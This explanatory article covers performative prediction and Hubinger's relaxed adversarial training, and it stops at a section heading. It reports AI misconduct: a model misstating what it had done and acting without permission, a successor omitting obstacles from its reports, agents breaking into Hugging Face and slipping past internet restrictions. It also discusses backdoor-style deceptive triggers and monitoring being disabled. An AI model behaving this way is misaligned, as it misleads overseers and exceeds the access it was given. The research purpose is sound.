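# Feedback loops and fixed points when training shapes the deployment distribution

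## How can training change the situations a model will later face?

Developers train a machine-learning model on one set of inputs, but after release it receives others, which they have to predict to prepare it well. Prediction is harder because those inputs depend partly on the training itself. People change how they work once they know what the model can do, attackers look for weaknesses that training left, and a model that does badly enough in tests may never be released.

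Economists recognized long before computer scientists did that a prediction can change the outcome it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this idea to Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory. Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that disturbed the predicted outcome. This influence is usually called performativity. Machine learning researchers mostly ignored it until 2020, when Perdomo and colleagues incorporated it into the field's standard mathematics.

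### The basic terms

A model's parameters, written together as θ (theta), are the numbers that training adjusts. The *training distribution* is the inputs on which developers train the model and how often each occurs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that wants to automate its lending. The bank's training distribution consists of past customers' financial records, each marked with whether the customer defaulted. The *deployment distribution* is the inputs the model receives after release and how often each occurs. For the bank, these are the applications that come in once the model has begun to decide on loans.

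*Distribution shift* is a difference between the training distribution and the deployment distribution. A model trained on a bank's records from a boom faces a shift if it is used on applications that arrive during a recession. A change in how often each kind of input appears is also a shift. For example, a chatbot may have seen every kind of question in training and still face a large shift after release because medical questions have gone from one in a thousand to one in ten.

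In *adversarial training*, an adversary (a person or another program) searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers then train the model on those inputs. Suppose a program writes thousands of disguised requests, known as jailbreaks, for help breaking into someone's email account. The developers then train the chatbot to refuse the ones that fooled it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model released that September, describes new training techniques for robustness, automated attackers that search for new jailbreaks, and repeat tests with jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Such an adversary needs some idea of what the model will encounter in use. In relaxed adversarial training, where the adversary may describe a whole class of inputs without producing one, that idea becomes an explicit forecast, which the training can make wrong.

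### A forecast that drivers act on

The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the deployment distribution that results from releasing a model with parameters θ. It is a function D: Θ → Δ(Z), where Θ is the set of possible parameter settings, Z is the set of possible inputs (together with the correct answers, where there are any), and Δ(Z) is the set of probability distributions over Z. Classical machine learning is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the basic version of the map has no memory, so the same model always leads to the same distribution, whatever its developers released before it.

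Kehrenberg and colleagues illustrate the idea with a navigation app at the end of a concert. An accident has partly blocked the main road, so the app recommends a small country road that looks faster. So many drivers follow the advice that the country road fills up and is no longer the fastest route.

Some invented numbers show the structure. Say 2,000 drivers are leaving, and the small road takes 20 minutes when empty plus one minute for every 100 cars on it. The app displays a forecast, f, of the time on the small road. If f is 20 minutes, every driver takes it; if f is 40 minutes, nobody does; in between, the number of takers falls in a straight line. A forecast of f then puts 100 × (40 − f) cars on the road, and the actual time is

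R(f) = 20 + (40 − f) = 60 − f.

A forecast of 20 minutes produces a drive of 40, and a forecast of 40 produces a drive of 20. Only a forecast of 30 minutes comes true, with 1,000 cars on the small road. That forecast is a *fixed point*, a state that the process returns unchanged. In this example, the forecast f corresponds to θ and the resulting traffic corresponds to D(θ).

Suppose an engineer corrects the app every evening by entering the time that drivers actually took the night before. Starting from 20, the forecasts alternate between 20 and 40 forever, so the corrections never reach the fixed point, even though it exists. For a full model, the equivalent of a fixed point is performative stability, which means that the model is the best fit to the distribution its own release produces. This differs from performative optimality, which means that no other model would do better on the distribution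 that its own release would produce.

The traffic forecast is self-negating, since a low figure attracts cars and pushes the true figure up. Other forecasts are self-fulfilling. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a video site whose model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video. The site therefore displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Lending can work the same way. A bank may charge a higher interest rate to a customer its model rates as risky, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

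When a forecast affects the outcome it predicts, its accuracy can be misleading. Some American school districts predict each student's chance of graduating and spend extra resources on those with low chances. If the help works, the student graduates and the forecast turns out wrong, which is what the district wanted. When a bank charges a customer a higher rate because it predicts a default, and the customer then defaults, the prediction is recorded as correct, but the bank doesn't learn whether the customer would have repaid at the ordinary rate. A self-fulfilling forecast can also have more than one fixed point, meaning that more than one forecast would come true. For example, a video may become popular if a high forecast earns it a prominent place, but stay unpopular if a low forecast keeps it out of sight.

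None of this happens unless somebody acts on the prediction. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which don't affect events, from public ones, which can. If an app calculated 20 minutes for the empty road and showed the figure to only one driver, it would be roughly right.

### Three channels from training to deployment

**People and institutions respond to the released model.** The bank's customers may change their payment patterns once they learn what the model rewards. A family may buy books because a model that predicts students' success counts the books at home, and school districts move money in response to such models. For general-purpose chatbots, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that any release will shift the inputs, especially if users adapt to what the new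 model can do. For example, users will start giving long programming jobs to a model that can finish them.

Attackers also respond to training, and more deliberately. Once training has blocked one family of jailbreaks, they have good reason to try another, so the mix of attacks after release depends on which attacks the training covered. For this reason, Kehrenberg and colleagues count adversarial attacks as a case of performative prediction. This dependence also explains why a developer would want new automated attacks as well as old jailbreaks, because the old ones measure resistance to methods that attackers may no longer use.

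**A model's outputs, and reports about it, enter later training data.** The effect is delayed, because the data first shape the successor model and only then its deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a cycle in which a developer releases a model, the data change in response, and the developer retrains on the changed data and releases again. The earlier model can also leave gaps in the data. A bank, for example, sees repayments only from customers whose loans its model approved, so the next model's training records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

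For language models, the routes are less direct. OpenAI's work on simulated deployment used ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data for model improvements, and the same permission lets it train the next model on conversations with the current one. Developers also gather text from the web, where chatbots' answers and news stories about chatbots accumulate. These routes clearly exist, but it is much harder to tell from outside how much data passes through them, since developers rarely publish what their training data contain.

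**Developers use test results to decide whether to release a model, and in what form.** A forecast can therefore affect deployment before it begins. OpenAI's simulation method explicitly forecasts how a model will behave after release. The company takes recent conversations with a released model, removes that model's last answer, has the unreleased candidate write a new one, and counts how often the candidate misbehaves. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note that the method's estimates can inform the decision to release.

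GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest recent case. OpenAI planned to launch it in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026 (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026), but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in an interview for Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

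OpenAI acted on that forecast, so the prediction that users would meet this conduct in October turned out false, but the prediction that they would meet it if the model were released was never tested. Williams and colleagues check forecasts against results by repeating their measurements on real traffic after release, which they can do only for models that OpenAI releases. Their record therefore leaves out models whose predicted conduct was bad enough to stop their release.

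The tests also affected the next release. *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter post by thezvi, excerpts the model's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. The model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had also adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests, after tests showed weaker resistance to jailbreaks. The omissions seem to be a milder form of the dishonesty that contributed to the scrapping of GPT-6.1, which suggests that the release decision depended on how severe the problem was. The public therefore received a different model from the one OpenAI had first planned to release, with different limits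 on what it would do.

### Where training stops

Some researchers think the boundary between "before" and "after" release is misleading. In the textbook picture, deployment is when the parameters stop changing, mistakes start to have real consequences, and the model first has contact with the outside world. These researchers argue that the three changes don't have to happen together. The Go program KataGo kept training while people were using it. Developers may use a half-finished model inside the company, and some skills are hard to teach without access to the real internet.

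Events in 2026 supported the critics' argument. Mint notes that many of the publicly known security incidents with OpenAI's agents involved internal models that the company never meant to release. In one incident, hundreds of agents assigned to complete a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to Bloomberg, the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff may use it, treating internal use as a deployment in its own right.

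Defenders of the distinction can reasonably reply that an advanced system may acquire most of its abilities and aims before anyone gives it real work, so the smaller amount of training it receives afterwards would matter less. The distinction also helps researchers remember that good performance in training does not guarantee good performance elsewhere.

Whoever is right, the feedback loop requires only that someone updates the parameters on one set of inputs and that the result affects a later set of inputs. Where training never stops, each update acts as a small release, and the loop runs faster.

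### Ordinary distribution shift

Many shifts have nothing to do with the model. OpenAI lists world events and the seasons among the reasons old conversations may not match new ones. The distribution map in performative prediction deliberately covers only the effect of releasing the model. We can tell the two kinds of shift apart by asking what would have happened under a different θ. The accident on the main road would have blocked traffic whatever the app displayed, but the jam on the small road would not have formed if the app had shown 40 minutes.

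The bank can respond to a recession by collecting fresh records and retraining its model, since retraining doesn't affect the recession. Retraining may not be enough when customers rearrange their finances to suit the model, because they can adjust again to suit the new one.

The causes are hard to separate in real traffic. Williams and colleagues used conversations with GPT-5.2 to forecast GPT-5.4's rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour, then estimated how much of the error came from changed inputs and how much from unrealistic simulation. Their worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents the action as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from the simulation. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor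 of about 2.5, due to changed inputs.

That modest figure is some evidence that one release in a series of similar models need not greatly change what users send. But it combines the model's own influence with everything else that changed between the two sets of conversations. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than between models, and OpenAI was changing the models' standing instructions during that time. The method also cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and a determined attacker's inputs could easily be that rare.

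## Where does the loop arise when an adversary has to forecast deployment?

OpenAI's simulation method starts from a record of real conversations. Developers worried about rare and dangerous failures often have no such record, because the situations that would trigger those failures may not have happened yet. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a version of adversarial training for this problem, and Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) turned the proposal into a formula. The loop arises in one term of that formula, the probability that a given situation will occur after release.

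### Why Christiano relaxed the adversary's task

If a chatbot gives a poor answer one time in fifty, its developers can collect the poor answers and retrain it. Christiano was thinking of systems powerful enough that a single failure could do irreversible damage, so good average performance would not be enough. He wanted to rule out a model that stays competent in an unfamiliar situation but uses its competence for a goal nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every failure in which a model just handles an unfamiliar situation badly.

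Unacceptable behaviour is conduct that training must rule out. Hubinger uses two conditions from Christiano to decide what counts. Developers should be satisfied with a model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, and requiring acceptability should not make a hard training problem much harder. Honest mistakes and failing to do anything interesting are both acceptable. Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* (2020) gives a reason for demanding so little. Requiring a model to make no mistakes seems excessive because humans make them too, whereas corrigibility (trying to keep people in control) looks easier to verify because it doesn't seem to depend on the field in which the model works.

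Ordinary adversarial training can miss unacceptable behaviour because the search takes too long. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find. The 20th then takes 12 days and the 30th takes 34 years, while the real world is complex enough to expose failures that the search never reached. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) describes the same weakness in practice, where adversarial training struggles to fix failures that differ from the attacks developers trained against.

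Longer testing helps only under a strong assumption. Hubinger supposes that a model has behaved acceptably at each of n training steps, will take m steps in deployment, and has the same independent chance of misbehaving at every step. If every value of that chance was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one unacceptable act in deployment is m/(m + n + 1). After a million clean training steps, the risk is about 1% for a deployment of 10,000 steps and about 50% for a deployment of a million. Both figures assume that nothing distinguishes deployment from training, but a deceptive model, which behaves well in training only to get through it, would look for a difference between the two.

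Christiano's example of a difference that no adversary could fake is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to codebreakers. It is the product of two primes, which nobody had published when Hubinger wrote. A model could behave well until it sees these primes and badly from then on. The model can recognize them with one multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to produce them, even if it understood the model perfectly. Someone may well publish the factors one day, and the released model could then come across them.

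Christiano therefore let the adversary describe an input instead of producing it, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Such a description is called a pseudo-input, and developers penalize the model if it would behave unacceptably on inputs that fit the description. Christiano set two requirements. It must be easy enough for a model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model does behave unacceptably, if one exists. The first requirement excludes descriptions on which no model could behave acceptably, such as "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone".

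*Latent Adversarial Training*, a 2022 forum post, describes the relaxed search as one over distributions of inputs, among other things, whereas Hubinger treats a pseudo-input as a predicate, a test that each input either passes or fails. A distribution includes the frequencies of its inputs, but the predicate "contains the factors of RSA-2048" doesn't specify how often a model will meet such an input. Hubinger's version therefore requires a forecast of that frequency.

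### The penalty, step by step

Let M be the model in training, which responds to each situation x with an action. Hubinger also needs an overseer that is more capable than M, and he builds it out of M itself. He writes it Amp(M), for "amplified", and in the simplest version it is a human who can consult M while answering a question. His starting point follows Christiano's proposal closely:

1. Amp(M) acts as the adversary. It answers the question of which pseudo-input is particularly likely to make M recommend an unacceptable action. The answer is Adv(M).
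2. Amp(M) then acts as the judge and answers whether M is unacceptable on that pseudo-input, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. This check is written C.
3. The answer becomes M's penalty, C(M, Adv(M)), which training tries to bring down to 0.

Hubinger saw two problems with this version. Developers care much more about situations that are likely to come up, but a yes-or-no penalty gives a probable situation and a far-fetched one the same weight. Somebody also has to write rules that keep out the impossible pseudo-inputs, which may be awkward to do. He deals with both by weighting each pseudo-input, written α, by its probability of arising:

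An adversary can estimate how likely a model M is to behave unacceptably in deployment with P(C(M, x) | x ∼ deploy) ≈ max over α of [ P(α(x) | x ∼ deploy) × P(C(M, x) | α(x), x ∼ deploy) ], where C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on input x, and α is a class of inputs the adversary proposes. Both factors depend on the deployment distribution, so the adversary has to forecast which inputs M will receive. The loop arises when those inputs depend on M itself. Training M against the estimate then changes the deployment distribution, and the adversary has to revise the forecast behind the estimate.

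Here "x ∼ deploy" means that x comes from the deployment distribution, α(x) means that x fits the description α, and C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. The left side is the overall risk, which developers want to know. The right side is the risk from the single worst pseudo-input, which is the probability that it arises multiplied by the probability that M behaves unacceptably if it does.

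Amp(M) has to estimate these probabilities as well. Hubinger defines P_M(A | B) as its answer to the question "What is the probability of A conditional on B?" The final penalty is then

L_M = P_M(α(x) | x ∼ deploy) × P_M(C(M, x) | α(x), x ∼ deploy), where α = Adv(M).

In a footnote, he also allows deployment to be a concrete set of inputs, in which case the overseer asks whether any input in the set fits the description. For example, suppose the overseer estimates a 5% chance that M will encounter the factors of RSA-2048 during deployment, and a 90% chance that M would then behave unacceptably. The penalty is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045. The penalty for a science-fiction scenario with a one-in-a-billion chance of arising is almost zero, even if M would certainly fail in it, so there is no need for a rule against proposing it.

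Multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that both things happen, so the right-hand side can't exceed the overall risk. It equals the overall risk when the description covers every input on which M misbehaves. A reader of the post pointed out that "any input at all" trivially meets that condition. Hubinger would allow a pseudo-input as uninformative as "an input such that M is unacceptable", but he notes that the whole difficulty then lies in estimating the probabilities.

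He gives two reasons for keeping an adversary anyway. Developers can give it useful information by specifying which pseudo-inputs to consider, and they can train it directly by rewarding it for proposals with high penalties. Both reasons favour proposals that are fairly specific.

### What the overseer has to get right

The penalty guarantees nothing unless the overseer is well calibrated. Hubinger requires that whenever Amp(M) estimates the probability that M will behave unacceptably in deployment to be below some small number, the true probability is also below it. Amp(M) therefore has to be calibrated on both of the probabilities it multiplies.

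The overseer cannot test how M would behave in a situation that nobody can create, but Hubinger thinks judging this may still be tractable. A condition that M doesn't know about or can't detect will not change its behavior, so the overseer only needs to consider conditions that matter to M. Because the overseer can use M, it should know about every condition that M knows about. One gap in this argument is a model that behaves well now but would become deceptive with more information or more time to think, because it has no trigger in mind that the overseer could discover.

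To judge whether the situation will arise, the overseer needs a good model of the deployment distribution. Hubinger calls this tough, and possibly dangerous, because the same knowledge could help a deceptive M decide when to misbehave. But the overseer can be quite unsure about most pseudo-inputs, he says, as long as its uncertainty doesn't keep the penalty high whatever else it learns. Suppose it thinks the chance of M meeting the factors could be anywhere up to 50%, but has inspected M and found only a 0.1% chance that M would behave badly on seeing them. The penalty is then at most 0.0005. A vague forecast of deployment is therefore tolerable when the overseer is very sure of M's conduct, but Hubinger regards that confidence as the hardest thing to obtain, since it requires a model transparent enough for the overseer to verify.

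Some later research aims to reduce the need for forecasting. In latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues use, the adversary disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its inputs, so nobody has to describe a future situation or say how likely it is. But Christiano had already warned that an adversary with too much control over a model's internals can trivially cause a failure. Developers who want to limit the adversary to failures that could arise naturally still need some idea of what the model will encounter. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* aims instead to estimate the probability of catastrophic behaviour without finding an input that causes it. That would avoid the RSA-2048 problem, but the probability depends on the distribution of inputs, so estimating it still requires assumptions about what deployment looks like.

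### How a proposal changes its own probability

Hubinger treats the deployment distribution in his formula as a fact about the world that the overseer has to estimate. A reader objected in a comment under the post that the distribution presumably depends on the outcome of training, because releasing the trained model may change the world considerably. The adversary proposes a pseudo-input before training has finished. The proposal determines the penalty, the penalty shapes the final model, and the final model affects which situations arise after release. Proposing a pseudo-input may therefore change the probability that made it worth proposing. In terms of the distribution map, "deploy" stands for D(θ), where θ is the parameters at the end of training, which depend on the proposals.

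The commenter asked whether such a system might have several fixed points, or none, and described how it could fail. If the adversary proposes a problematic pseudo-input, training predictably makes that input less likely to arise, so the adversary has less reason to propose it. But if the adversary doesn't propose it, training doesn't suppress it, and it becomes likely again. The commenter called this a "faint worry" and wondered whether it might be "basically moot". Nobody in the thread replied to the objection. The commenter mentioned that Hubinger had said in conversation that he preferred to inspect the model directly for a property such as myopia, and suggested a few other possible solutions.

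Even if the worry is faint, it bears directly on the calibration condition, which requires the overseer's forecast to be true of the deployment that follows after the forecast has affected training. Only a fixed point satisfies this condition, just as only a forecast of 30 minutes came true in the country road example. If there is no fixed point, no overseer can be calibrated in this sense, however much it knows.

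For some pseudo-inputs the problem barely exists. Whether mathematicians publish the factors of RSA-2048 has little to do with how a developer penalized a chatbot. Training can change what M does on seeing the factors, but the chance of its seeing them stays about the same. (A model good enough at mathematics to help find the factors would be an exception.)

The pseudo-input "the model's monitoring has been disabled" is very different, because M's own conduct affects how likely it is. Training can push that probability in either direction. If M was inclined to switch off its monitoring, a penalty for misbehaving when nobody is watching may weaken that inclination and make the situation rarer. But if M passes every test, its operators may come to trust it and cut back on monitoring to save money. Training would then make the situation more common while improving M's conduct in it, so the probability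 of the situation multiplied by how badly M behaves in it could rise or fall.

Many pseudo-inputs fall between these examples. Hubinger mentions a model that waits until the year 2030 to misbehave. Training doesn't affect when 2030 arrives, but it does affect whether anyone is still using the model then. The situations that most worry safety researchers are probably closer to the monitoring example, since they tend to involve how much access and freedom the model has, which people decide partly based on its record.

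### An illustration with two pseudo-inputs

A toy case with invented numbers shows how the adversary can end up with no consistent choice. The adversary has two candidates, A and B, and may propose only one. Each candidate's score is Hubinger's product, forecast for the model as it will be when training ends.

Situation A is one where the model's monitoring has been disabled. If training never targets A, there is a 50% chance that A arises and an 80% chance that the model behaves unacceptably if it does, which gives a score of 0.40. If training always targets A, these chances fall to 5% and 40%, which gives a score of 0.02. Training has no effect on situation B, which has a score of 0.10.

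Suppose the adversary settles on A. Training then targets A, A's score drops to 0.02, and B would have been the better proposal. If the adversary settles on B instead, training does not target A, its score stays at 0.40, and A would have been the better proposal.

The adversary can escape by choosing at random. Let q be the probability that it proposes A, and suppose A's score falls in a straight line as q rises:

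score of A = 0.40 − 0.38q.

This equals B's score of 0.10 when q = 0.30/0.38, or about 0.79. At that value the candidates tie, so the adversary has no reason to change its behaviour and its forecast comes true.

| What the adversary does | Score of A | Score of B | Better proposal, given these scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always proposes A | 0.02 | 0.10 | B |
| Always proposes B | 0.40 | 0.10 | A |
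| Proposes A with probability 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Neither |

The random strategy leaves a risk of 0.10 from the worst pseudo-input. The straight line is only a simplifying assumption. If a little training removed most of A's risk, the balance would come at a lower q.

A consistent forecast does not necessarily make the model safest. If A and B can never happen together, their combined risk is 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 at the balance, but only 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12 if the adversary always proposes A. The adversary's claim that A is the worst danger then turns out false, but only because training acted on it, as with the school districts' graduation forecasts. This should not bother developers who want a safe model more than an accurate forecast.

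The problem also depends on the adversary having to choose between A and B. If it could propose "A or B", training would reduce A, but the combined description would still score 0.12, more than A or B alone, so the proposal would be consistent with its own effect. Under Hubinger's formula, a broader description never scores lower than a narrower one inside it, so "any input" is always a consistent answer. But that answer doesn't tell developers where the model fails, which was the reason for having an adversary.

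### One choice or many rounds

So far the toy case has used the static reading of the penalty, which treats training as a single decision where one value of q determines how the model turns out. In practice, adversarial training happens in rounds, and each round starts with the model that the earlier rounds produced. On this cumulative reading, the adversary searches in each round for the pseudo-input that is worst for the current model.

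The oscillation then disappears. In the first round A scores 0.40, so the adversary proposes it, and training lowers its score to 0.02 (if one round is enough). In the second round B scores higher, so the adversary proposes B. A doesn't become dangerous again just because the adversary has stopped proposing it, since the change from training is still in the parameters. The adversary proposes B from then on. If B did respond to training, the adversary would move on to whatever scored highest next.

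The oscillation returns only if one of two things is true. The first is that the model forgets. Suppose A's score rises by 0.03 in every round that doesn't target it. After one round on A, its score is 0.02. It then rises to 0.05, 0.08 and 0.11 while the adversary works on B, at which point A is the worst again. The adversary therefore spends one round in four on A for as long as training lasts. But after the first round A's score never goes above 0.11, so even this cycle is much milder than a swing between 0.02 and 0.40. Experiments are needed to find out how much real models forget.

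Alternatively, the overseer may forecast the model at the end of training instead of judging the current one. In the first round it may reason that later rounds will deal with A, give A a score of 0.02, and propose B. If it reasons the same way in every round, the model is never trained against A, and the released model carries the full risk of 0.40. A better overseer would foresee this and propose A, but once it expects to do so reliably, A no longer seems worth proposing. This is the static problem spread over many rounds, and a mediocre forecaster that only extrapolates from the current model would never run into it.

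The cumulative reading assumes that a low score means a low risk. Christiano warned that if developers repeatedly train away the failures they can see, they may be left with those they can't understand. Another reader of Hubinger's post similarly argued that training against the acceptability check could teach a model to appear acceptable. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but answered that the check only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Developers would then face ordinary overfitting, which he thought was solvable, rather than a model trying to trick them. If he is wrong, the adversary may move on to B while A is still as dangerous as before.

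On the whole, the 2019 formula supports the cumulative reading. The penalty L_M, the adversary, the overseer and the acceptability check all depend on a particular model M, so developers have to recompute them as M changes. Hubinger also imagines a sequence of models over the course of training. If the overseer finds unacceptable behaviour, it can search back through the sequence for where the behaviour first appeared, and developers can retrain from just before that point. This procedure doesn't require the adversary to keep the same proposal throughout training.

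Hubinger never says which model he means by "deploy". His calculation has n training steps followed by m deployment steps, and an overseer that took this order literally would forecast the world that the finished model brings about. It would still judge the conduct of the present M, so the two probabilities in the penalty would describe different models. Halfway through training, the overseer might give a very low probability to the monitoring being disabled, because it expects the finished model to leave its monitoring alone. The penalty for A would then be small even if the present M would behave terribly with its monitoring off, and training would lose the pressure that was supposed to make the finished model safe. The commenter wondered whether Hubinger had meant deploying the current model with no further training, in which case both probabilities would describe the same M.

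## When does a fixed point exist, and does retraining reach it?

The commenter under Hubinger's post wondered whether the loop between forecast and training might have several fixed points, or none. Researchers have answered much of this question for a simpler loop with no adversary, in which a model is repeatedly released and retrained. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call this repeated risk minimization, because each new model is the best fit to the data that the previous release produced. They proved that retraining settles on a single model under certain conditions, and built small examples in which it never settles.

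### Two meanings of "best"

Let z be one piece of data, such as a loan application together with whether the applicant later defaulted. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly a model with parameters θ does on z. *Performative risk* is a model's average loss on the data that its own release brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z ∼ D(θ).

Here E means the average, and θ appears twice because the model affects both the predictions and the data. A model can therefore be the best in two senses:

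- The *performatively optimal* model, θ_PO, is the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z ∼ D(θ). Each candidate faces the data that it would itself produce.
- The *performatively stable* model, θ_PS, is the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)] with z ∼ D(θ_PS). Every candidate faces the same data, namely the data that follow from releasing θ_PS.

Retraining a stable model returns the same model, so stable models are the fixed points of retraining. A developer can check for stability by fitting the best model to current data and seeing whether it beats the released one on those data. Optimality is much harder to check, because it also depends on the data that other releases would have produced, which the developer hasn't observed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where the developer sees no evidence against the model even though a better one may exist.

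### The biased coin

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Before each toss, the model receives a signal x, either +1 or −1. It forecasts heads with probability ½ + θx, while the true probability is ½ + μx + εθx. Here μ is how much the signal reveals by itself, and ε is how strongly the forecast pulls the true probability towards it. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0.

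When μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, a model with θ = 0 always forecasts 50%, but on tosses where x = +1 the coin lands heads 70% of the time. The best fit to those tosses is θ = 0.2, which forecasts 70%. Releasing that model raises the true frequency to 74%, so the next fit is θ = 0.24, and the one after that is 0.248. The sequence converges to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast and the true frequency are both 75%.

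The optimal model is different. With these numbers the performative risk works out as

PR(θ) = 0.25 − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ² = 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.6θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333.

| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Forecast of heads when x = +1 | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Actual frequency of heads when x = +1 | 75.0% | 76.7% |
| Loss from the coin's randomness | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
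| Loss from miscalibration | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Expected loss | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model achieves the lowest loss by making the coin more predictable. Its exaggerated forecast pulls the frequency of heads further from 50%, which lowers the loss by more than the exaggeration raises it. The forecast is therefore miscalibrated, since the model predicts a probability of 83.3% for an outcome that happens 76.7% of the time.

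Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which means fitting the data as they are, from *steering*, which means moving the data to where the loss is lower. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.1944, which is higher than the stable model's. Releasing the optimal model shifts the data and lowers its loss by 0.0111. A platform that steers its users this way improves its score by changing what they do, so low performative risk isn't obviously good. A developer who wants forecasts that can be taken literally may prefer the stable model, even at a slightly higher loss.

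### Why retraining can converge

The main theorem in Perdomo and colleagues' paper uses three quantities:

- ε, the *sensitivity*, limits how far the data move when the model changes. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the distributions they bring about are at most εd apart. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to reshape one pile of earth into the other (amount moved times distance moved). For the coin, raising θ by 0.1 changes the outcome of 2% of tosses.
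- β, the *smoothness*, limits how fast the gradient changes when either a data point or the parameters change. The gradient is the slope of the loss, which determines the correction that training applies to the parameters.
- γ, the *strong convexity*, is a lower limit on the curvature of the loss. If the loss is a bowl above the space of parameters, a large γ means that its sides rise steeply.

If ε is below γ/β, exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

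The proof compares two released models whose parameters are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients at any given parameter setting differ by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, a gradient difference of that size moves its minimum by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore brings the two models closer together whenever εβ/γ is below 1. This makes retraining a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeating it leads to a single fixed point.

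In the coin example, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by 0.2, so it falls from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and then 0.002. Convergence is much slower when this factor is close to 1. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold, but with a factor of 0.99, the same reduction takes nearly 700 rounds.

### How it can fail

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose the model forecasts a single number θ, the outcome is 1 + εθ, and the loss is the squared error, for which γ/β is 1. With ε = 1, the outcome is always one more than the forecast, so there is no stable model and each round of retraining adds 1 to the forecast. With ε = 2, there is a stable model at θ = −1, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, moving further from it each round.

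The navigation app in the concert example is exactly at this limit, because each extra minute in its forecast shortens the actual drive by a minute. If the small road slowed by one minute for every 200 cars instead of every 100, the actual time would be 40 − f/2. Starting from 20 minutes, nightly corrections would then produce forecasts of 30, 25, 27.5 and so on, settling at about 26.7.

The sensitivity measures the strength of the feedback but not its direction, which also matters. In the original traffic example, an engineer who moved the forecast only halfway to last night's figure would take it from 20 to 30 minutes, where it would stay. Smaller corrections don't help when the outcome is 1 + 2θ, because each one moves θ further from the fixed point at −1. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, proved that γ/β is also the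 exact limit on sensitivity for repeated gradient descent, in which the developer takes one small training step per release. A suitable step size guarantees convergence below the limit, but in some cases no step size works at or above it.

Even when feedback is weak, retraining may not converge if the loss has no curvature. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of the loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and an outcome y equal to εθ. The only stable model is θ = 0. If θ starts even slightly above 0, y is positive, so retraining moves θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next round moves θ to 1, and θ alternates between the two ends forever, however small ε is. Developers can add curvature with a penalty that grows with the square of the parameters.

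### When no stable model exists

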